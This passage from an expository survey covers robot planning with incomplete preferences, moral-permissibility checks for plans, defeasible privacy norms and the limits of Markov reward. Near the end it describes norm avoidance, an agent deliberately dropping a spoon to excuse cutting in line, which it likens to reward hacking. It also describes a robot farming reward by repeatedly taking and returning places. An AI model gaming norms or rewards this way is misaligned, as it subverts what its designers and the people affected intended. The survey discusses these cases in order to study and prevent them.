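P(an outcome at least as good as x) ≥ Q(an outcome at least as good as x),

and the inequality is strict for at least one x. In the garden, this means comparing the probabilities of "best", of "best or pair" and of "best or tulips only". For x = "worst", the probability is always 1.

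The 2024 paper adds two alternatives, the strong and weak* orders, which compare different sets of outcomes. The choice can reverse a verdict. Take a risky policy that gives "best" or "worst" with equal probability, and a safe one that gives "pair" or "tulips only" with equal probability:

| Order | Probabilities compared | Risky policy | Safe policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | best; best or pair; best or tulips only | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | risky dominates |
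| Weak* | best or pair; best or tulips only; anything but worst | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | safe dominates |
| Strong | all four of these | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | neither dominates |

The orders disagree because they make different assumptions about how good "best" is. If "worst" is worth 0, the weak order in effect assumes that "best" is worth at least as much as "pair" and "tulips only" combined, while the weak* order assumes that it is worth at most that much. Bob stated neither assumption, and the strong order makes neither. Under the strong order, one policy dominates another only if it does at least as well on average under every scoring that fits Bob's ranking. Rahmani and colleagues note that this order is known to give conservative results. That seems like the right default for a person who has deliberately left some outcomes unranked.

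### Many undominated policies

To find good policies, the planner pairs each state of the garden with a state of the preference automaton. The combined state records where the robot is, what it has pollinated so far, and in what order. This increases the number of states from 10,460 to 36,649. Each probability that the stochastic order compares is then the probability of finishing in a certain set of states, and the planner tries to maximise all these probabilities at once. Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-objective Markov decision process.

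A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy raises one of these probabilities without lowering another. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy is undominated under the chosen stochastic order. There are usually too many of these policies to list, so the researchers sample them by giving each probability a random weight, finding the policy with the highest weighted sum, and repeating this 1,000 times.

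The weights add up to 1, and each one counts towards every outcome in its set. Under the weak order, "best" is therefore worth 1 and "worst" 0, while "pair" and "tulips only" are each worth the weight on their own set. Here are four of the published policies, with these implied values:

| Value of pair | Value of tulips only | Best | Pair | Tulips only | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
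| 0.412 | 0.122 | 11.0% | 68.9% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.484 | 0.309 | 20.1% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

None of these dominates another. The chance of achieving "best" never gets much above 24% because it takes all 12 available steps, so any delay rules it out. Reaching the tulips takes only seven steps, so a robot that tries for "best" and fails will often still achieve "tulips only".

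The method narrows the choice by ruling out policies such as staying at home, which guarantees "worst". But the remaining policies range from an 81% chance of "pair" to a 74% chance of "tulips only", and choosing between those two is much like making the comparison that Bob declined to make. Using weights doesn't avoid that comparison, because any set of weights assigns a number to both outcomes and so ranks them. Drawing the weights at random lets chance decide what Bob did not. Showing him a few of the policies would be better, though he may be unable to choose between those too.

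Even equal weights influence which outcome the robot pursues. In a second version of the garden, the robot moves in the intended direction only 70% of the time. With equal weights, "pair" is worth one third as much as "best" under the weak order, one half as much under the strong order and two thirds as much under weak*. As this ratio rises, the robot has less reason to risk trying for "best", and the chance of "pair" rises from 82% to 93% to 95%.

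### More goals and more questions

The combined automaton can become very large because each new goal multiplies the number of states. Ten goals with four-state automata give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined states. Many may be impossible to reach, as in the garden, but this isn't guaranteed. The strong order has a similar problem. With ten outcomes that are all incomparable, it requires comparing 1,022 probabilities, while the weak order requires comparing ten.

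Bob's ranking of goals is fixed, so if cutting the queue is acceptable to get a spoon but not to get a soda, the designer has to write the reason into the goals. The line-cutting study alone had 25 reasons.

The planner also has to get the ranking from someone. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents an algorithm for learning the whole preference automaton from a user who compares pairs of histories. For each pair, the user can say that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Deciding whether any automaton of a given size fits the answers is NP-complete, but the algorithm is fast and finds the right automaton if the answers cover enough cases.

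Rahmani and Fu tested the method on Bob's preferences, using simulated answers that contained no errors. With 50 histories, each compared with half of the others, it found the right automaton in one of ten trials. With 200 histories, it succeeded in nine of ten. However, this required at least 10,000 comparisons to learn six states and four outcomes. A real gardener would not answer that many questions, and would also have to tell "equally good" from "incomparable" each time without a small-improvement test. Rahmani and Fu suggest choosing the questions more cleverly as future work.

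Other follow-ups add more decision-makers. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, study two players with opposite preferences. They give rank 0 to the outcomes that no other outcome beats, remove those, give rank 1 to the outcomes that nothing remaining beats, and so on. In the garden, "pair" and "tulips only" would both have rank 1. An outcome is never worse than one with a higher rank, so the ranks are enough to find a strategy with the best guaranteed result whatever the opponent does. This takes much less computation than maximising several probabilities, but it covers only the worst case. It also assumes exactly opposite preferences, which people in a queue and the robot's owner rarely have. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025)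 uses preference automata to find Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

### Trading down without noticing

Incomplete preferences may leave an agent open to a series of trades that makes it worse off. Suppose a robot has arranged x⁺, which is fair to the strangers and takes ten seconds off their wait. Someone suggests y, holding the friend's place, instead. Since y is not worse than x⁺, the robot may agree. Then someone suggests x, which is fair to the strangers but doesn't save them the ten seconds. Since x is not worse than y, the robot may agree again. It now has x, which is worse than x⁺, although neither trade was for something worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends an argument of this kind as a compelling reason to think that rational preferences must be complete.

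However, the robot's preferences permit these trades without requiring them. Someone with cyclical preferences strictly prefers each new option, so has a reason to make every trade, whereas the robot could have kept x⁺. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses this distinction. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The article proposes a rule for choosing over time and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids foreseeable losses. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari, and also concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

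Planners can miss the problem if they check one step at a time. In Kulkarni and Fu's work, a robot looks for opportunities to improve the outcome it can guarantee. In one example, a cleaning robot can't be sure of reaching region B or region E, both of which its owner prefers to A. But if it moves west, it is certain to end up somewhere from which it can reach one of them. It can do this without ranking B against E. However, their safety condition only requires that no single step makes the guaranteed outcome worse. The steps from x⁺ to y and from y to x both satisfy it, even though together they lead from x⁺ to x.

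Choosing a whole policy at the start avoids this loss if the model includes the trades, because a policy that keeps x⁺ dominates one that is certain to end in x. But if the second offer comes as a surprise and the robot replans from scratch, it compares only y and x, and neither dominates the other. To avoid the loss, it has to remember that it gave up x⁺ and refuse anything worse than x⁺. A robot that never had x⁺ could accept the same offer.

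Some critics think this makes the preferences complete after all. *Why Not Subagents* claims that systems with incomplete preferences tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. A reply objects that this claim considers only one decision rule, which is short-sighted. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that under that paper's rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete.

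The commenter has a point about behaviour, since a robot that has settled on one of Bob's policies may act just like one whose owner ranks "pair" above "tulips only". But the opposite ranking would protect the robot from bad trades equally well. The money pump is therefore a reason for the robot to stick to a choice, or at least to remember what it gave up, though it isn't evidence that Bob would have made the same choice.

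## Planners that check ethical principles and changing norms

The planners described so far look for the plan that best fits someone's preferences. A program can also check whether a plan is morally permissible. The check only has to return yes or no for each plan, but someone still has to choose the ethical principle it applies. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) turned several well-known ethical principles into such checks.

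### One queue and three principles

Their model extends classical planning with events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, such as a runaway tram moving down its track, and with a function u that gives a moral value to every fact and to each of the agent's actions. Negative values are bad, zero is neutral and positive values are good. The value of a state, u(s), is the sum of the values of the facts true in it. An action can have a negative value even if all its effects are good, because in some moral theories the value of an action is separate from the value of its effects.

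Suppose a plan consists of the actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ and ends in the state sₙ. These are the conditions for it to be permissible:

- **Act-deontology:** u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action in the plan.
- **Utilitarianism:** u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every final state s′ that the agent could have reached.
- **Do-no-harm:** every bad fact that is true in sₙ would still be true at the end if the agent skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the agent skips that one too.

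Suppose a robot at the deli has to fetch sugar for a diabetic, who will fall ill if he doesn't get it within five minutes. Waiting in line takes ten. The robot plans to cut in line and buy the sugar. Getting the sugar has a value of 5, the illness −10 and a delay for the people in line −2. The act of cutting has a value of −1. (All these numbers are invented.)

Act-deontology forbids the plan because cutting in line has a negative value. Utilitarianism permits it because the final state is worth 5 − 2 = 3, compared with 5 − 10 = −5 for waiting and −10 for doing nothing. Do-no-harm forbids it because the line is delayed at the end and wouldn't have been if the robot hadn't cut in. The diabetic would then have fallen ill, but this doesn't affect the test, which covers only harms present when the original plan ends.

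Act-deontology and do-no-harm agree here, but not about every plan. The robot could ask the people in line to let it through, which is a neutral act, and they might agree:

| Plan | Act-deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in line and buy sugar | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Ask to go ahead and buy sugar | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Wait in line and buy sugar | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

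Lindner and colleagues also formalize a principle based on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. It forbids any plan that ends in harm another plan could have avoided. All three plans fail, because the robot can always avoid the delay by waiting and the illness by going ahead.

The principle of double effect gives the most sensible answer. It allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. It also requires that no action is bad, that the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and that the final state has a positive value. Only the plan in which the robot asks to go ahead meets all these conditions. But if the robot can't speak, the principle forbids both remaining plans.

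The verdicts depend heavily on how the designer describes the actions. To forbid cutting for a soda but not for a dropped spoon, the designer has to treat them as different actions. Act-deontology evaluates each action separately, so it permits dropping a spoon on purpose to cut the line and get a soda, provided that dropping spoons and ordering sodas are neutral. Do-no-harm can be too strict, because its verdict doesn't depend on the reason for cutting. It forbids cutting to fetch a spoon if this delays the line at all and the delay counts as a harm, although 85% of participants in the line-cutting study accepted cutting for this reason.

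The tests also differ in how long they take. The act-deontology test checks each action once, while the do-no-harm test has to check combinations of actions. Suppose a robot cuts in line twice, and either cut alone would delay the line. Skipping one cut still leaves the line delayed, so only skipping both shows that the robot caused the delay. A plan with twenty actions has over a million combinations, and Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm test is coNP-complete. The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete because it compares the plan's result with every final state the agent could have reached.

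Checking finished plans is wasteful if most of them fail. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, instead change the planning problem so that every plan the planner finds is permissible. For act-deontology, they delete the bad actions. For do-no-harm, they add a fact that records whether the plan produced a given harm, much like the "has cut" fact in PDDL3. The plan must then end either without the harm or without a record of having produced it.

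This version of do-no-harm is simpler but stricter. If the line is already delayed when the robot cuts in, the original definition permits the plan because the line would be delayed anyway. The simpler version forbids it because the robot's action had a bad effect that is true at the end.

Krarup and colleagues use these altered problems to answer questions such as "Why cut in line rather than ask?" Their program produces a plan in which the robot asks, then compares it with the original plan under the chosen principle. In a user study, such explanations helped people understand which principle a robot was following. People could therefore notice when a robot follows a principle they reject, but they would still have to agree on a better one.

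### Values in order of importance

A designer who doesn't want to rely on one principle can list several values and say which matter most. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write each value as a formula in the temporal logic used earlier to describe Bob's garden, so a value can concern the whole course of a plan. They sort the values into numbered levels, with the most important at level 1.

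The comparison of two plans starts with the values that each satisfies at level 1 and moves to the next level whenever these are the same. At the first level where they differ, a plan is better if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value at that level that the other violates, neither is better. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that counts the satisfied values at each level, which makes any two plans comparable.

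The levels are necessary because a robot often can't satisfy all its values at once. Grandi and colleagues imagine one that must either kill someone or leave a door open. Without levels, each option satisfies one value and violates the other, so neither ranks higher.

The four-sodas problem, in which four thirsty customers outweighed the rule against cutting, can be written with three levels:

1. No customer goes without something they medically need.
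2. The robot never cuts in line (□¬c, where c stands for cutting).
3. Each customer who wants a soda gets it within five minutes, with one value per customer.

If the diabetic needs sugar, cutting satisfies level 1 and waiting doesn't, so the robot cuts. If four customers, or even four hundred, want sodas, both plans satisfy level 1 but only waiting satisfies level 2, so the robot waits.

This is the right result, but the same ordering gives the wrong one when someone with a paper cut wants a plaster. That is a medical need too, so under level 1 the robot must cut in line, no matter how many people it pushes past or how many times it does so. Counting the violations at level 2 doesn't help, because level 1 has already determined the choice.

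One could rank emergencies above the rule against cutting in line and minor medical needs below it. Then no number of minor needs would justify cutting in line even once, and whether someone with a migraine could cut in line would depend on whether a migraine counts as an emergency. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees. With PDDL3's fixed weights, enough small benefits can outweigh anything, while with levels they never outweigh anything ranked above them. Neither approach seems right for medical needs, which range from trivial to urgent with no obvious place to draw the line.

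The formula □¬c also shares a flaw with the PDDL3 example, because the robot can violate it only once. After cutting in line for the diabetic, it would cut again for four sodas. Using the counting version with a separate value for each trip to the front would fix this.

Grandi and colleagues add the owner's desires to a robot's ranked values as an extra level, and call the position of that level the robot's degree of morality. In their example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or it can sound an air horn. The horn is annoying, and dangerous near an operating theatre. Avoiding danger is at level 1 and avoiding annoyance is at level 2. If the desire to deliver without delay is at level 3, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, someone can move that desire up to level 2, ahead of avoiding annoyance, and the robot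 then uses the horn, except near an operating theatre.

That is a simple way to make a robot respond to context, but no formula represents the context itself, such as the fact that a patient is waiting for the blood. A person or another program has to notice this and change the setting, which then applies to all of the robot's desires. If a deli robot's desires are moved above the no-cutting rule to help a diabetic, the robot could also cut in line for its owner's soda.

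Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, since one only has to simulate both and check every formula. Deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether the robot can satisfy all its values at once. With acyclic CP-nets, finding the best outcome is quick, but comparing two outcomes can be very hard. A CP-net gives the best combination of features without considering how to achieve it, whereas a planner has to search for a way to get there. Classical planning is already PSPACE-complete, so adding values doesn't put the problem in a harder class in the worst case.

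The ordering also makes choices easy to explain, because the robot can cite the first level at which the better plan did better. A robot that cut in line could report that the diabetic would otherwise have gone without sugar, whereas a robot that used weights would have to report a sum.

### When outcomes and moral theories are uncertain

These tests assume that the robot knows what its actions will lead to and that its designers have chosen a principle or an ordering. In practice, a robot may not know whether a customer who looks faint needs sugar, and its designers may not know whether to judge its actions by rules or by outcomes.

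The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a method called hypothetical retrospection for decisions with uncertain results. The person deciding imagines each way each option could turn out, and considers whether she could then defend her choice, given what she knew when she made it. A good choice is one she could defend however things turn out. She may regret a bad result, but the result alone doesn't make her choice wrong if the risk was reasonable.

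Researchers in machine ethics have adapted this idea to planning. One can argue for or against a plan from the standpoint of each possible outcome, and the arguments can draw on several moral theories.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the faint customer has low blood sugar, with the same values for illness and delay as before. If the robot waits and he collapses, its decision is objectionable under an outcome-based theory, because the expected harm of waiting was 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the harm of cutting the line would have been only 2. If the robot cuts the line and the customer was just tired, it delayed the others unnecessarily, but the same figures justify its decision. Under a rule-based theory, cutting is objectionable whether or not the customer was ill, because the robot knew it was breaking the rule, and waiting is not objectionable in either case.

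An advantage of arguing this way is that the two theories don't need a common unit, so nobody has to say how many points of illness a broken rule is worth. However, every plan now faces an objection from one of the theories, so the robot needs a way to choose between plans. It could add up the probabilities of the outcomes in which each plan is open to objection. That gives 1 for cutting and 0.5 for waiting, so the robot would wait and accept an even chance that the man collapses. If waiting is also open to objection when he turns out to be fine, because it was reckless, the two plans tie. Putting the outcome-based theory first makes the robot cut, but then the designers have to decide which theory is more important, which is what they were unsure about.

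### Rules drafted by a language model

All these methods need someone to write the rules and values for a particular planning problem. A principle such as beneficence (doing good for others) is too general for a planner to use. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a person and a language model turn such principles into rules for one problem.

They give the example of a self-driving car that could take an unauthorised shortcut. The shortcut may be justified if a passenger needs urgent medical attention, but on a leisure trip the car should probably follow the usual traffic rules. The principle of beneficence applies in both cases but supports a different route in each.

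The person works through four pages. On the first, she uploads the planning problem in PDDL, describes the initial situation and her assumptions, and names the principles that should apply. The language model then proposes rules in ordinary English, explains why it proposed each one, and labels the ethical features as good or bad (dishonesty, for instance, is bad). On the second page, she corrects, deletes or adds rules and rates the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. The model translates the result into an extension of PDDL for ethical rules, and she checks this code on the third page. Another program converts it into ordinary PDDL with action costs, and a standard planner solves the problem. The last page shows the plan next to the one the planner would have produced without the ethical rules.

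For the deli, the person might enter "beneficence" and "fairness" and get a rule that the robot shouldn't cut in line unless someone needs urgent help. She could notice that the rule has no exception for a dropped spoon and add one. She might also find a missing rule by comparing the two plans, for example if the "ethical" plan begins with the robot dropping a spoon.

The prototype comes with example problems about self-driving cars, care for the elderly, and firefighting and rescue. Zhong and colleagues don't report a user study, but they cite an earlier evaluation of the underlying method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open language model from early 2025. The generated rules scored 0.82 for similarity on Sentence-BERT, which compares the meanings of sentences, and the model generated code successfully 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional.

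Neither figure shows that the rules are good. Scores like this mostly reflect whether two sentences are about the same thing, so "the robot may cut in line for a soda" could score high against a rule forbidding it. The code failed in more than one case in six, and code that runs can still encode the rule incorrectly. A newer model would probably do better on both measures, but it matters more whether a person reviewing the rules would catch the remaining mistakes. Zhong and colleagues assume that users know some PDDL and concede that most of the domain experts they have in mind probably don't. Those experts could check the English rules but would have to trust the code without checking it.

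The 1-to-5 ratings become action costs. If the planner adds these costs together, the four-sodas problem returns, since five breaches of a rule rated 1 count as much as one breach of a rule rated 5.

### Karli's medical records

The person using such a system writes all the rules before planning starts. People more often state a rule and then add exceptions as their lives change. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, imagine that Karli tells an AI agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she gets married, she allows it to tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. When she has children, she requires it to share her health conditions with them.

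Classical logic can't handle these three statements together, because the ban covers everything that the other two allow. Olson and colleagues treat norms as defeasible, so that one can give way to another without anyone deleting or rewriting it. The agent stores each statement as a norm frame, which has three main parts. For the statement about prescriptions, they are:

- **Context:** the listener is Karli's husband.
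- **Behaviour:** the agent reveals Karli's prescriptions to the listener.
- **Evaluation:** optional. The other possible evaluations are obligatory and impermissible.

A norm is active when its context is true. If Karli got divorced, her permission would stop applying to her former husband without her having to withdraw it, as long as the agent learned of the divorce.

The agent finds conflicting norms by comparing the behaviours they cover. One norm subsumes another if it covers every act that the other covers. The ban on sharing medical records subsumes the permission about prescriptions, because revealing a prescription is one way of sharing medical records. The agent can work this out only if it already knows that prescriptions are medical records. The paper's formal definition states the subsumption relation the other way round, but its proofs and examples use it as described here.

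The agent also needs a default for acts that no statement covers. Under prohibitive closure, it treats an act as forbidden unless it can prove the act is permitted. Under permissive closure, it treats an act as permitted unless it can prove the act is forbidden. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information and permissive closure for simple ones such as walking or sitting.

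Under prohibitive closure, an act is permitted if an active permission covers it and no active ban defeats that permission. A ban defeats a permission in two cases. In one, the ban came later and subsumes the permission. In the other, the ban covers the act in question but doesn't subsume the permission, and then it makes no difference which came first. For each kind of conflict, this gives the following results:

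| How the norms overlap | Result |
|---|---|
| They cover the same acts | the later norm wins |
| The ban is broader | a later permission creates an exception; a later ban cancels the permission |
| The permission is broader | the ban creates an exception, whatever the order |
| Each covers some acts that the other doesn't | the ban wins where they overlap, whatever the order |

Suppose Karli has made her three statements and her husband asks what prescriptions she is taking. Her permission about prescriptions is active, since he is her husband, and it covers the act. Her only ban, on sharing medical records, doesn't defeat the permission in the first way because it came earlier, or in the second way because it subsumes the permission. The agent may therefore tell him. If he asks about her health conditions instead, the agent has to refuse by default, because one of her permissions concerns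 prescriptions and the other concerns the children, so neither covers the act.

Suppose Karli says again, "Do not share my medical records." This ban is later than both permissions and covers everything they allowed, so the agent may no longer tell her husband or her children anything. That is right if she has changed her mind. But she may only have been reminding the agent of the general rule after a stranger asked about her health, and most human listeners would assume that the exceptions still held. Withholding private information is at least the safer mistake. The same reading would do harm if a robot applied it to a repeated "no cutting" rule, because the next diabetic would have to wait at the back of the line.

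The order in which norms are given can also have effects that the designer may not expect. Suppose John tells a robot not to cut in line at the airport and later says that it may cut in line. If the airport is part of the first norm's context, both norms cover the same behaviour, so the later one overrides the earlier one and the robot may cut in line at the airport. If the airport is part of the behaviour ("cutting in line at an airport"), the ban is narrower than the permission, so it remains an exception. The two versions mean the same thing in English, but only the second gives the result John presumably wants. They differ because the published rules compare how general the behaviours are but not how general the contexts are.

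### SocialBot

The agent checks these verdicts before it acts. Each plan has the extra precondition that the person concerned would consider the act permissible. If the agent can't prove this, it doesn't carry out the plan.

As a result, an obligation permits an act but never prompts it, so "you must share my health conditions with my children" has the same effect as "you may". If Karli collapses and her children don't know that she is diabetic, the agent may tell them if they ask, but nothing in the formalism makes it look for them. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, which simplifies the reasoning but leaves out much of what people mean by an obligation, especially in emergencies.

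Olson and colleagues tested the approach with SocialBot, an agent that people can talk to on Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what food, drinks and academic subjects they like, say who may know this, and ask what other people like. SocialBot uses prohibitive closure. If someone asks what Karli likes, it looks up her preferences and then checks whether she would permit sharing them with that person. If she wouldn't, it replies that it can't say.

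For the experiment, Olson and colleagues wrote 1,536 short dialogues covering every combination of conflict type, preferences, norms and questions within this domain, and labelled the correct answers by hand. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, and another user asks a question. In one, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, that SocialBot must not share his drink preferences with Socrates, and that it may share his preferences about juice. Socrates then asks what Plato likes. The ban covers more drinks but only one listener, while the permission covers one drink but every listener, so neither rule falls entirely within the other. The ban takes precedence where they overlap, so SocialBot correctly replies that it can't say.

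SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. Olson and colleagues compare this with random guessing among five possible replies, which is a very weak baseline for a program that applies fixed rules. The perfect score shows that SocialBot understood the sentences and applied the rules as intended, but not that the rules capture what people mean, because the researchers wrote both the dialogues and the correct answers. A real person in Plato's position might well have meant the second statement as an exception, so that Socrates could hear about the juice. The researchers are collecting conversations with real users, which could help settle such cases. They also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of action and that the agent follows one person's norms at a time. At the deli, where cutting in line affects everyone waiting, it would have to weigh the norms of several people.

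An agent can exploit a defeasible norm by creating an excuse to break it, since dropping a spoon on purpose activates the permission to cut in line just as an accident would. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. In his thesis, agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, while a separate program reasons about whether a norm applies, including exceptions to exceptions. To test ways of preventing norm avoidance, Alcaraz varies whether the agent or something outside it makes the norm inapplicable, and whether the agent could have reached its goal without breaking any norm. Unlike the customer whose spoon slips out of his hand, a robot that drops its spoon on purpose when it could have waited in line both makes the norm inapplicable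 itself and passes up a way to comply.

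## What a reward function cannot express

Alcaraz's agents need a separate program to reason about norms. Building the norms into their rewards would be simpler, but for some norms no choice of rewards works. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, usually takes this simpler approach. For example, a robot might lose points for cutting in line to get a soda but not for cutting in line to replace a dropped spoon.

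The setting is a Markov decision process, as in Bob's garden. A reward function R adds a number for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The value of a policy is its expected return. This kind of reward is called Markov because it depends only on the current state and action.

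In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If he is right, every norm about queues corresponds to some reward function, and the designer only has to find it.

### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this claim by separating the task a designer has in mind from the rewards she uses to convey it. She can state the task in three ways:

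- as a set of acceptable policies;
- as a partial order on policies, which can also separate bad policies from terrible ones;
- as a partial order on trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has a higher value, from the starting state, than every policy outside it. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal value. A reward function expresses an ordering of policies if their values match that ordering, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns match it.

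Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express. Some are unsurprising. If a robot never cuts in line, a norm about apologising after cutting doesn't affect its return, so no reward can separate a policy that includes the apology from one that doesn't. Other cases look like ordinary instructions, such as crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

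### Treating two queues alike

Suppose a robot serves two queues at a deli, one at the counter and one for takeaway orders. In each queue it can serve people strictly in order (treatment 1) or let people with small requests go first (treatment 2). The owner accepts either treatment but wants the robot to treat both queues alike. The robot moves between the queues on a timetable that doesn't depend on which treatment it uses.

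Let V(i, j) be the value of giving treatment i at the counter and treatment j to the takeaway queue. Let c be the expected number of times the robot serves the counter, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ, and let d be the same number for takeaway. The timetable is fixed, so c and d are the same for all four policies, and

V(i, j) = c·R(counter, i) + d·R(takeaway, j).

Adding the values of the two equal-treatment policies uses each of the four rewards once. So does adding the values of the two unequal ones. Therefore

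V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) = V(1, 2) + V(2, 1).

A reward function cannot rank both equal-treatment policies above both unequal ones, because the two pairs must have the same total value. If the equal-treatment policies are worth 10 each, the unequal ones are worth 20 together, so at least one unequal policy is worth 10 or more.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must act differently in two states. Swapping the names of the treatments in one queue turns one case into the other. They add that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor lets a reward function express the preference, so the fixed timetable makes the proof easier but isn't essential.

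The general reason is that an agent can always improve a policy that isn't optimal by changing what it does in a single state. If strict order everywhere is the best policy and treatment 2 everywhere is worse, then changing the treatment in one queue must improve on treatment 2 everywhere, even though any such change makes the policy unequal. If the two equal-treatment policies tie for best, each treatment is optimal in each queue, so mixing them is optimal too.

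The owner could avoid the problem by rewarding only strict order, but she may want whichever equal treatment is faster. Suppose strict order saves two minutes at the counter and treatment 2 saves five minutes in the takeaway queue, assuming equal numbers of visits. Rewarding speed alone leads to unequal treatment. She can work out that treatment 2 everywhere is the faster equal option and add a penalty of 3 for strict order at the counter. If the takeaway saving later falls to one minute, strict order everywhere becomes the faster equal option, but the penalty still steers the robot to treatment 2. She therefore has to work out the faster equal option before she can write the reward, and do so again whenever the times change.

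### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. It first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another by at least ε gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the algorithm returns those rewards. Otherwise there is no suitable reward, as with the two queues.

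For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare each one with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single action. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the designer's list, but a full order on policies is as impractical to write out as a full ranking of outcomes.

The algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that produces the right behaviour in one deli may therefore fail in another, even if the norm is the same.

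One experiment tested how common such failures are by using random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting tested, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the argument about single changes, but random sets of policies don't resemble human norms, so the experiment can't show how often reward functions fail to express those norms.

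### Remembering the earlier treatment

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests a practical use for a negative answer, as a sign that the description of the state may lack something the task requires. Here it lacks a record of how the robot treated people earlier. The designer can add one with a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. This one remembers the first treatment and penalises any departure from it:

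| Memory | Robot uses treatment 1 | Robot uses treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | reward 0, remember 1 | reward 0, remember 2 |
| Treatment 1 | reward 0 | reward −10 |
| Treatment 2 | reward −10 | reward 0 |

The learning algorithm treats each combination of queue and memory as a state, which gives six states instead of two. The reward for treatment 2 in the takeaway queue can now depend on what happened at the counter, so the proof no longer applies. The owner can add a reward for speed and let the robot learn which equal treatment is faster. The penalties can stay the same if the savings change, as long as no saving is worth more than 10.

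*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work. A similar machine with two memory states could distinguish between the travellers at airport security. It would penalize going to the front for someone who has never stood in the line, but not for someone who stepped out to use the bathroom.

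Designers don't always have to build the memory by hand. *Rewarding Behaviors* attaches rewards to temporal-logic formulas about the past and generates the extra states automatically. Newer, more flexible variants of reward machines include stochastic reward machines, which allow rewards that vary by chance, and first-order reward machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) discusses the first-order kind, which its developers say can express conditions over whole sets of objects. That would suit a rule that the robot may go ahead if everyone in line has agreed.

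However, extra rewards can create new incentives. If a designer gives the robot a point each time it returns a place it took unfairly, the robot can earn points by repeatedly taking places and giving them back. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same problem with a runner who wants to beat her time from the day before. Unless she also minds getting slower, her best strategy is to alternate between getting slower and getting faster. The standard safeguard is to choose extra rewards that cancel out whenever the robot returns to the state it started in, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Such rewards can speed up learning but can't introduce a new norm.

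### How much to remember

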